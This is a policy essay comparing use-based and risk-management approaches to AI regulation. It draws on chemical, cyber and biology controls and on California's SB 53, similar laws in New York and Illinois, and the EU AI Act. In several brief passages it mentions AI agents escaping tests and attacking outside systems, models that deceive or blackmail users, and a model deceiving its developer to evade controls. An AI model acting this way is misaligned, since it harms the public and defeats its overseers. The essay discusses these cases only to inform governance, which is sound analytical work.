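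Open-weight models strengthen the case for use-based rules. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it, and the developer may be in a country whose government has no interest in trying. A legislature can still punish those who misuse the model within its territory, without restricting a researcher who modifies the same weights to study a disease.

Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, argue that it is practically impossible to guarantee how AI systems will behave, so governments and companies should limit the systems' use and consequences. They base this on several years of building a system of AI agents that values companies' shares. If they are right, a law that requires proof that a model is safe will either block every model or accept inadequate proof.

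### Preparing society for misuse

A society can also reduce harm without catching the person responsible. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call this resilience and consider it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely only on aligning models or keeping them from people who would misuse them. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defending against phishing with better email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

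In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argues that managing risk in the industries that use AI is as important as managing it in frontier models, and that developers can't manage the risk alone. A hospital has to secure its own network, because no AI developer can install its updates or train its staff.

Kapoor and colleagues think people and organisations, more than AI capabilities, will determine how fast society changes. This gives institutions some time to adapt. But organisations that change slowly are also slow to defend themselves, while a criminal group can use a new model on the day it appears.

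The same group's experiments are only partly reassuring. Frontier agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. This supports the group's view that AI is much weaker at open-ended work than at tasks with checkable answers. But breaking into a computer has a checkable answer, so attackers may benefit from the kind of progress that has been fastest.

Resilience also costs money, and people who didn't create the problem pay most of it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this and think developers should morally bear some of the cost because they profit from the beneficial uses, but see no legal tool to make them pay. A levy on large developers to fund shared defences could be one, although the government would still have to decide which defences to buy.

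### Harm without an outside user

Some harm occurs before a model has any customers. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites AI experiments in 2026 that led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. These attacks happened during research, development and testing, so a law that applied only to businesses using released models would not have covered any of them.

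Defenders of use-based rules can reply that a developer running its own model is also using it. A law could easily say so, and would then be able to cover a company that kept a model private to trade on financial markets. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that use-based regulation could address some of that risk. Such rules help less when an agent breaks out of a test. Computer crime laws usually require intent, and the developer may have intended only to measure the agent's ability. To prevent the next escape, the law would have to require better containment during testing, which would regulate how the developer manages risk.

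Rules for reporting harm to the public can also miss these events. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face could go unreported in the EU unless regulators interpret the Act according to its purpose.

### Defects that users cannot see

Training can also give a model a dangerous tendency that appears only after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a model that might deceive, blackmail or defraud its users. Making users responsible for that risk would be pointless, because they are the potential victims and can't inspect how the developer trained the model.

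Even a careful business will seldom see a model's rare faults. If a model does something seriously wrong in one task out of 10,000, a company that gives it 500 tasks a month will see this about once every 20 months, and will probably dismiss it as a fluke. A developer that handles 100 million tasks a month will have about 10,000 examples to study each month, if it can recognise them.

To address this, the EU requires providers to document their systems and pass instructions to deployers. This works for known limitations, such as a hiring tool's poor performance on handwritten forms, but not for faults that neither party has found. In the supermarket example, the software company bought the underlying model and may know little more about its training than the supermarket does. Only the frontier developer can properly investigate such faults, so a use-based law must include duties for that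 developer if it is to address them.

### Offenders beyond the reach of the law

Punishment deters a rational criminal only if the chance of being punished, multiplied by the severity of the penalty, exceeds the gain from the crime. Suppose a fraud earns $1,000 and the penalty is as bad for the offender as losing $100,000. The chance of punishment must then be above 1 per cent to deter the fraud. If police can solve 200 cases a day and criminals commit 10,000, the chance is 2 per cent, which is enough. If AI raises the number of frauds to 100,000 a day and police still solve only 200, the chance falls to 0.2 per cent, which is too low to deter them.

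Ball makes a similar point with the example of 10,000 successful AI frauds in a day. Under a purely use-based system, the police would have to respond to each one, while the developer whose model made them possible might have no duty to act. Ball considers it unjust to place the whole burden on the police and taxpayers.

The calculation is too pessimistic if a few people commit most of the frauds, because a single arrest could stop thousands of them. A large operation that runs through one company's servers is also easier to trace. Neither point helps much when a foreign group runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

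Deterrence does not work against someone who wants to kill large numbers of people and expects to die in the attempt. Use-based law can still allow authorities to intervene earlier by prohibiting preparations and controlling what the person needs, as chemical weapons law does with certain ingredients. That works only if the attacker needs something the authorities can watch. The more of the work a model can do on an ordinary computer, the fewer chances they have to intervene.

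### Uses missing from the list

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can foresee the important uses of general-purpose models, some of which may create new kinds of scientific, commercial or military activity. The EU's nudification ban suggests that legislators can be slow to act even on a well-known use. Apps that undressed women in photographs had been around since 2019, but the AI Act came into force in August 2024 without a specific ban on them. The ban came 28 months later.

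Legislators can shorten the delay by letting a regulator add to the list, as the European Commission can for high-risk uses in fields the EU's rules already cover. They can also rely on ordinary law to catch what the list omits, since fraud law, for example, applies even when the method is new. Ordinary law works well when a new use causes a familiar harm and the victim can identify who caused it. It works much less well for a new kind of harm that no existing offence describes, or for a harm so large that compensation and punishment afterwards would be of little use.

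## How dual-use chemicals, software and biology are regulated

Lists of prohibited uses and lists of dangerous things both go out of date. Governments have long dealt with both problems in regulating dual-use materials and tools, which can serve good or bad ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals according to their purpose but relies on lists of chemicals for most inspections. Export controls on hacking tools first focused on the tools themselves and later shifted towards who was buying them. The United States keeps a list of dangerous organisms and has separate rules for experiments that might create new ones.

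### A broad ban on chemical weapons and a short list to inspect

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 member states, defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Under this rule, known as the general purpose criterion, any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making toxic chemicals) counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The US Bureau of Industry and Security repeats this definition in its regulations.

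A city may therefore keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect its water, although armies used chlorine as a poison gas in the First World War. The same cylinders become chemical weapons if someone stores them to gas people. Quantity helps to reveal intention, since a laboratory that tests antidotes might need a few grams of nerve agent but would struggle to justify half a tonne. The ban also covers a new poison as soon as a chemist makes it, without any amendment.

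But inspectors can't investigate intentions at every plant that handles something poisonous. Routine declarations and inspections mostly follow three lists, called schedules, none of which includes chlorine. The OPCW, which enforces the treaty, explains in *Science For Diplomats Annex on Chemicals* (2019) that the schedules identify chemicals for verification and do not define chemical weapons. Schedule 1, which has the strictest rules, contains chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or ingredients for them. Under the American rules, reproduced in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, a plant must declare itself if it produces more than a set amount of a listed chemical. For Schedule 2, processing or consuming the chemical counts too.

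The Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, were not listed in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2020. On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian double agent Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The British government identified the poison as a Novichok called A-234 and blamed Russia, according to ChemistryViews. The attack was illegal under the treaty's general purpose criterion. However, the verification and declaration rules for Schedule 1 chemicals applied to the agents only once members listed them, as Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment* explains.

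In November 2019 the members agreed to add five families of chemicals, including the Novichoks. Chemistry World reported that these were the first additions since the treaty took effect. They came into force on 7 June 2020, according to OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019), 27 months after the attack. Part of the delay was political, because Russia, which Britain blamed for the attack, at first objected. Russia dropped its opposition to the proposal from Canada, the Netherlands and the United States after the others accepted its own proposal to list different chemicals, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*.

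A schedule can cover a whole family of chemicals through a general formula, so a small change to a molecule doesn't necessarily take it off the list.

The Salisbury case shows that the lists had a gap and how long it took to close. It can't show whether listing an agent prevents anyone from making it, because a government willing to break the ban can also leave a laboratory out of its declarations. It also doesn't show how much the declarations cost ordinary chemical companies.

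### Hacking tools and the people who defend against them

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2015) that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods whose export they will control. In 2013 they added products related to "intrusion software", which is roughly software that gets past a computer's defences to take or change data, or to make the computer follow someone else's instructions. Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* explains that the new controls covered products specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. For example, a console for running spyware on other people's phones would need an export licence, but the spyware would not.

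The American draft rule, published in the Federal Register in May as *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It expressly covered products for penetration testing, in which a company has experts attack its own network to find weak points. Officials would normally have refused a licence for anything with a "zero-day exploit" capability, meaning the ability to use a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Exporters would still have had to apply for licences to supply American companies' subsidiaries in most countries, the governments of four close allies and certain other recipients, but officials would have looked favourably on those applications.

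Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, objected that the draft would cover much defensive work. Antivirus companies study captured malware by running it in a sandbox, a sealed environment that has to communicate with the malware to be useful. Training courses have students break into deliberately weak programs. Cisco had released a tool that recovered files for victims of the TeslaCrypt ransomware. Because the tool worked by breaking the ransomware's protections, it met every part of the definition of intrusion software. Any product specially designed to deliver such tools would apparently have needed a licence.

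The Department of Commerce responded to such worries by saying it would not control malware samples or information on how to find flaws. Bratus answered that researchers also need to explain to each other how attacks work, and that a full explanation of an unknown flaw is the knowledge needed to exploit it. Companies often share this information only under confidentiality agreements. The draft exempted published material, so a researcher could have posted the details of an attack online without a licence, but might have needed one to send them privately to a foreign company that could fix the flaw. Explaining them to a foreign graduate student in the United States could also have counted as an export.

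Not everyone who cared about computer security opposed the controls. The campaign group Privacy International argued in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the controls were aimed at spyware and did not restrict researching, developing or selling exploits. EFF (2015), an American digital rights group, noted that Britain had implemented the same agreement without affecting the reporting of flaws. This suggests that careless American drafting caused part of the problem. But Bratus traced the phrase about communicating with intrusion software to the Wassenaar text itself, which no national government could fully fix alone.

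Commerce withdrew the draft in late July 2015, according to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members narrowed "communication with" to "command and control" and exempted technology exchanged to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. The American rule that took effect in March 2022 allows most exports of these tools without a licence. Exporters still need one to sell to most government customers in countries that raise security concerns, and for any sale where they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission. The rule still covers only listed tools, but whether an exporter needs a licence now depends largely on the customer and the purpose.

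The evidence of burden consists mostly of predictions. The 2015 draft drew 264 comments, many from companies and researchers with an interest in the outcome, but it never took effect, so nobody could test those predictions. The government estimated that an application would take 58 minutes to complete, not counting the wait for an answer. That wait may matter more than the paperwork, because an unreported flaw remains open to attackers in the meantime. The objections were specific enough to be convincing about the draft's wording, but they don't show whether a narrower rule keeps spyware from abusive governments, which can also buy from sellers in countries that don't apply the controls.

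### Listed organisms and risky experiments

American rules on biology take two approaches. The Federal Select Agent Program controls listed organisms and toxins, such as the SARS coronavirus, and anyone who possesses, uses or transfers one must register unless an exemption applies. Other policies cover research according to what it might produce, though until recently they also used lists. A 2014 policy, for instance, applied to certain kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents and toxins.

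*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) dropped the list from this second set of rules. It bans federal funding for work on any biological agent if the work is meant to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, one of seven results and serious harm to society could follow. The results include making the agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or evade immunity, and recreating an extinct agent. An independent board must review projects that might produce such a result before an agency funds them.

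| | Select agent rules | 2026 research policy |
|---|---|---|
| **What the rule depends on** | Whether the agent is on the list | What the work might produce |
| **Who is covered** | Anyone with a listed agent, including private laboratories | Researchers and institutions with federal life-science funding |
| **Who makes the first judgment** | The government, when it writes the list | The lead researcher, then the institution |
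| **Main check** | Registration and inspection | Signed statements, of which the board may audit up to 25% a year |
| **Main penalty** | Civil, criminal or administrative penalties | Loss of federal funding for up to five years |

The new policy can cover organisms that don't exist yet and so couldn't be on a list of known pathogens. It names mirror organisms, which scientists would build from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. The government can also add to the select agent list, but only after someone has recognised a particular danger. In November 2021 it added certain hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and Covid-19, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), an audit for Congress.

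A list is much easier to apply, and inspectors can check compliance. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reports 196 inspections in 2024. Yet even a clear list misses some laboratories. *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* cites an official count of at least 100 discoveries of listed agents at unregistered facilities since 2003, or around five a year. Some may have been forgotten samples rather than attempts to evade the rules. The count also excludes any samples that remain undiscovered.

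Rules based on results depend far more on judgment. The 2026 policy covers a possible result if experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", and reasonable experts can disagree about that. In ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the US health department defends the change, saying it replaces several complex and subjective policies with a single clear standard. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, doubts that this standard is clear. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that agencies could implement it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive".

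There is some evidence of the restrictive kind of error. The government suspended research of this type in 2025, pending the new policy. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects remain on hold and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. This could happen because a laboratory that grows drug-resistant tuberculosis to learn which mutations doctors should test for is producing one of the seven results, and a cautious official may not want to decide whether serious harm could follow. The suspension continues until agencies have issued guidance and set up the reviews. The policy's deadline for the guidance is 120 days in one passage and 180 in another, so either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027.

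Earlier rules may have erred in the other direction. GAO reports that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents on the 2014 list. Yet by July 2025 the NIH had referred only four projects for the separate, department-level review of research on enhanced pandemic pathogens. Researchers modified three, and the fourth received no funding. Most work on a listed agent doesn't make it more dangerous, so few referrals don't by themselves show that the rules failed. Researchers could also avoid the review by removing the risky part of a proposal, which may be what the reviewers wanted, even though it would look like evasion in the statistics.

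It is unclear whether these rules have made the public safer. GAO found no outbreak in the literature it reviewed that had been identified as definitely resulting from this kind of research, although one of the eight experts it interviewed was convinced that Covid-19 had. The experts split evenly on whether the research had helped to produce vaccines and treatments. Without agreement on the harm or the benefit, it is hard to estimate how much harm a restriction prevents or how much benefit it blocks.

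Privately funded research is the clearest gap in coverage. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that federal policy generally does not cover such research beyond the select agent rules. The 2026 policy requires institutions with federal funding to report risky work that others fund, but it only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar procedures.

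### How far the comparison holds for AI

Chemical and biological controls have the advantage of applying to physical materials. Someone who wants a large stock of nerve agent has to buy ingredients and run equipment, and inspectors can compare the amounts with the stated purpose. But anyone with a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost, and the same copy can help both a hospital and a criminal. The quantity test in the general purpose criterion therefore has no good equivalent for AI.

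Hacking tools are a closer match to AI models because both are easy to copy. The later Wassenaar rules depend on the customer and the purpose, and a developer can check both if it runs the model on its own servers. Applying the exemption for published material to AI would be dangerous. If a developer needed a licence to supply a powerful model to vetted foreign customers but not to publish the weights, the law would encourage publication, which nobody can reverse.

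AI developers also know less in advance about what they are making. Chemists know a molecule's structure before making it, and similar structures often have similar effects, so a schedule can list a whole family of chemicals. Inspecting a model's weights reveals nothing comparable. Developers learn much of what a model can do from capability evaluations after training, so any list of dangerous models would come late. At the pace METR has measured, AI models' time horizons would grow about 180-fold in the 27 months that the Novichok amendment took. A regulator could still combine a broad ban on supplying AI for mass harm with routine inspection of a short list of models, but it would need the power to change the list within weeks, without the agreement of every interested party.

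The 2026 biology policy offers a more useful way to handle late discoveries. Researchers must keep reassessing their work, and if it may have become dangerous as the policy defines it, they must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A law could require the same of a developer whose model shows an unexpected ability during training. The penalty would have to be different, because losing federal grants is a serious threat to a university laboratory but a minor one to a company funded by investors and sales.

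For biological weapons, regulators can still control the physical work even if a model did the design. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or organisation of concern. The policy applies once a federally funded researcher proposes to make what the computer designed. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene a group to monitor AI's use in biology. Someone building a designed virus also usually needs to order DNA, and the supplier can screen the order. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the new American screening policy covers only federally funded science, and calls on Congress to extend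 it to everyone else.

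## Requiring developers to manage risk

Process-based AI laws leave developers to judge the danger of their own models, much as the federal policy on risky biology research leaves the first judgment to the researcher who plans the experiment. A legislature can pass such a law without knowing what the next model will be able to do, but how well the law protects people depends heavily on what developers promise.

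### How the duty works in California

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and its main duties fall on large frontier developers. They start by identifying risks. State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) limits this to "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

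- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out a lot. If AI agents carried out 100 unrelated cyberattacks that each caused $20 million of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come close to the threshold. A cyberattack that a human hacker directs also seems to fall outside the definition, however much the model helps. Yet such attacks were one of the main dangers that led Anthropic to restrict its Mythos model.

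Next, the developer writes its frontier framework, which has to cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, security, incident response and the company's internal use of its models. Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help someone make a nerve agent. It might set its threshold at the point where the model helps chemistry graduates plan a synthesis that they couldn't plan alone. For any model above the threshold, it might promise to block such requests and to have outsiders try to defeat the block before release. The developer has to choose the threshold and the safeguard itself because the law doesn't specify them.

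The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The developer can make that decision without an official's agreement.

The transparency report is due by the day the model is released and must include basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments, with the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must separately give the state a summary of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

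The developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. A large developer must also review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

### What New York, Illinois and the EU do differently

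New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act copy most of this, including the definition of catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act imposes its own duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet them.

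| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Framework duties start** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| **Regular filing or report before release** | No filing to register | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement from 2027, renewed every year | Safety report to the EU's AI Office before a model goes on the market |

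New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amendment that largely rewrote it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White). The amendment requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. New York's 72-hour reporting period also begins once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so the developer can't wait to finish an internal investigation before reporting. Pozza and colleagues add that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make further rules.

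Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the annual independent audit, which starts in 2028, as the main difference from the other two states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make it easier to verify what they claim about their models.

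The EU's Code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the AI Act whether or not they follow it. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show their compliance in other ways, and that the Commission can enforce the Act by demanding access to models or recalling them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

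A developer that signs the Code must give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The three American states let developers publish their risk summaries on the day of release, so a regulator there may learn of a weak assessment at the same time as the public.

The EU rules also cover more kinds of harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. It found that all nine rely on developers to publish a safety framework and to assess and mitigate risks. But the EU adds risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which may never produce a single incident with 50 victims.

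### Why Coglianese and Crum prefer a leash

Coglianese and Crum base their case for management-based regulation on three premises. The first is that AI varies too much for uniform rules. Regulation works by generalising, so it needs a fairly stable class of products that cause similar problems for reasons people understand. A cancer-screening tool, a chatbot and a self-driving car have little in common, and small changes in training can make even similar systems behave differently.

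Their second premise is that AI changes too quickly for a regulator to know in advance which actions to require or forbid. A fixed rule can therefore fail or even do harm. For example, a ban on using race as a variable won't stop a model from discriminating if the model can infer race from postcodes. The ban might also prevent developers from detecting and correcting that discrimination.

The third premise is that developers know more about their systems than regulators do. Coglianese and Crum conclude that the law should require developers to look for possible harms, plan how to prevent them, check the results and revise the plan. They compare this approach to a leash, which someone must keep holding, unlike a roadside guardrail, which needs no attention once installed. The leash can also vary in strength, so a system with a bad record might need more frequent monitoring or a regulator's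 approval of the company's plan.

Coglianese and Crum illustrate the benefit with a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't correctly classify her or predict whether their paths would cross. They suggest that an outside review of the company's plan might have led to more testing at night. The review could have done so only if the reviewer had thought of a problem that the company's engineers had missed.

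The first two premises make a good case against prescribing how to build AI, although frontier developers are much more alike than AI companies in general. The third explains why developers should choose the methods, but not why they would choose ones that protect the public when others are cheaper or faster. Coglianese and Crum recognise this problem and warn that, without continuing oversight, firms may simply "go through the motions". Their argument therefore supports a duty to manage risk combined with an active regulator much more strongly than it supports a law that only requires companies to write and publish a plan.

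### Theft, sabotage and internal use

A process-based rule can also cover dangers that don't depend on what a developer's model can do or how customers use it. Suppose an employee steals the training methods that made the developer's latest model unusually efficient and sells them to a rival. If efficiency improves about sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a year's worth of new methods would let the rival train an equally capable model with about a sixth of the computation.

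Criminal law can punish someone who steals the methods, if the police identify the thief. A duty to manage risk can make the developer limit how many people can read the methods before any theft occurs. Such a duty can also make the developer guard against an employee secretly disabling the software that monitors AI agents, and manage the risks of a model it uses only for its own research.

SB 53 deals with these dangers unevenly. Its security provision requires a developer to protect unreleased model weights from both outsiders and its own staff. The provision does not mention algorithmic secrets, so a developer could satisfy it while leaving its training methods on a shared drive. The law does not mention employees who sabotage safety systems either, although a developer could cover them under internal governance.

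Internal use is covered much better, because the framework has to address catastrophic risk from it, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

### Companies that set their own standard

Suppose two developers test whether their models can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The first promises not to release a model that succeeds in more than 1 per cent of attempts, then releases one that succeeds in 2 per cent. The second sets its limit at 20 per cent and releases a model that succeeds in 15 per cent. The second model is much more dangerous, but only the first developer has broken its framework and can be penalised for doing so.

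A law like SB 53 therefore makes ambitious promises legally riskier than modest ones. New York requires detail, which makes it harder to hide a weak standard behind vague wording but doesn't make the standard stronger.

In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the main objection of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is that no existing law or current proposal requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. This fairly describes the three American state laws but is too sweeping for the EU, whose AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks as well as describe how they do so. ARI wants the government to have the final say on standards, with input from developers, and to have a clear procedure for restricting a model that poses substantial risks.

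California's legislature found in SB 53 that voluntary frameworks were already established practice among the major developers, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law mainly made those voluntary promises enforceable. This is worthwhile because a company that quietly ignores its own policy now risks a lawsuit as well as bad publicity. The law also gives outsiders documents they can compare.

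The industry had a large influence on what the law demands. CSIS found that the modest bills, which mirrored existing company practice, became law, while the most demanding ones failed. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's bill began with a similar requirement and lost it after fierce opposition. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely.

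### Documents in place of safety work

A second worry is that developers will put their effort into writing documents instead of making models safer. Part of SB 53 does little except produce documents. A smaller frontier developer can satisfy the transparency requirement by giving its website address, contact details, and five basic facts about the model, none of which shows whether the model is dangerous.

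Large developers have to publish more, but readers may still struggle to judge it. The law requires summaries of risk assessments, and developers can remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to keep the full version for five years and, where they can do so safely, describe what kind of material they removed and why. Some of this secrecy is necessary, since a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen could be dangerous. But readers may not be able to tell from a summary whether a developer spent a month on serious testing or a few days asking the model easy questions.

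The paperwork is unlikely to take up much of a large developer's safety budget. Developers can reuse the model documentation they already publish, and a company with revenues above $500 million can afford the extra staff. The greater danger is that legislators and the public will trust a well-written framework when the work behind it is poor. To detect that, someone outside the company has to see the actual tests.

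### Weakening a framework within the law

SB 53 allows a developer to lower its own standard. The developer must justify a material change to its framework, but it doesn't have to show that the new version is as safe as the old one, and the state can't reject the change. The developer also has 30 days to publish it. Read literally, the law would let a developer relax a safeguard, release a model under the new rules the next day and publish the change four weeks later. The developer would have to summarise its risk assessment in a transparency report on the day of release, but the report might not make clear that the framework had changed.

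According to ARI, all three leading developers have "walked back or worked around" their own safety commitments over the past two years. ARI wants binding federal standards, so it has a reason to describe the record harshly. It also doesn't list the changes it means, so it is hard to tell how many were serious retreats and how many were sensible corrections.

A developer can reserve the right to do less under its own policy, as OpenAI did. In its April 2025 revision, the company wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached conditions, including that it would announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit the adjustment, but a less careful rival could still lead OpenAI to be less careful itself.

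It is sometimes reasonable for a developer to loosen its safety commitments. It may find that a test it promised to run measures nothing useful, or that a safeguard blocks thousands of medical researchers and hardly any attackers. If the law banned every relaxation, developers would promise less from the start. A better rule would require developers to give notice, with evidence for the change, before a weaker safeguard takes effect. A regulator could then object before release, and the developer could still correct its mistakes.

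### SB 53's first year

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. Governments may entrench bad policy if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law lets developers design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence and gives public bodies some power to verify it. Legislators can then draw on that evidence when they write later laws.

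SB 53 should therefore be judged partly by how much the government and the public have learned from it. There was plenty to learn during the year. Singer and colleagues note that models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, dangers that were largely hypothetical when the law passed.

Yet according to the state, the Hugging Face hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, probably because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Theft of model weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of 50 victims or $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can count even if no one is injured, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed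 to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. An agent can therefore break into another company's systems without its developer having to report it.

This is a serious flaw in a law meant to give early warning. Aviation regulators learn from near misses as well as crashes, and an escaped agent that injures nobody is a near miss. California could require reports of any escape from containment or any unauthorised access to someone else's systems. Officials would receive more reports of minor events, but they could sort the reports by severity.

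The public also can't yet tell how many reports California has received, if any, or what they contain. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services' first anonymised summary is due by 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

Singer and colleagues still support the approach, calling SB 53 a critical first step. But they say California needs to ensure it gets enough information on serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also consider it an open question how detailed frameworks must be. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the answers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services. These moves give the group unusual expertise, but are also a reason to check its favourable view against what the state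 publishes in January.

### When principles should become rules

The choice between trusting developers and prescribing their methods is a matter of degree. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places each requirement on a spectrum. A principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", is at one end and leaves the company to interpret it. A rule, at the other end, prescribes a specific action, such as following a particular test protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, while principles adapt better to new technology and discourage box-ticking.

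Schuett and colleagues suggest asking how well people understand the risk, whether a specific action would clearly reduce it, how much companies need certainty, and how far their interests match the public's. Whether the legislature, a regulator or a standards body should then fill in the details depends on who has the expertise, who can update the requirement quickly, and whose interests match its purpose. The answer can differ for each requirement in the same law.

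For frontier AI, they recommend starting mostly with principles because the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are new. They also assume that regulators can more easily judge a company's safety practices than write detailed rules, and that a few very large companies can cope with some legal uncertainty. As good practices emerge and regulators gain expertise, the requirements should generally become more specific.

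Their argument about incentives is less conclusive. Developers may underinvest in safety because other people would bear much of the harm from an accident. This could favour specific rules, because companies can't be trusted to interpret principles generously, but it could equally favour principles, because companies would look for loopholes in specific rules. Schuett and colleagues conclude that developers need close supervision in either case. They suggest that developers might have to submit a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough) before release, and that some regulators might even work permanently in developers' offices.

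California adopted only part of this approach. Schuett and colleagues would require developers to keep risks at an acceptable level, with close checks on whether they do. SB 53 contains no such principle, so the state has no general standard for judging a framework inadequate. New York and Illinois follow the same model. Adding a duty to keep risk acceptable would answer the objection that companies write their own standard, while leaving them free to choose their methods. It would also require a regulator with enough expertise to decide what is acceptable, and no state has yet shown that it has one.

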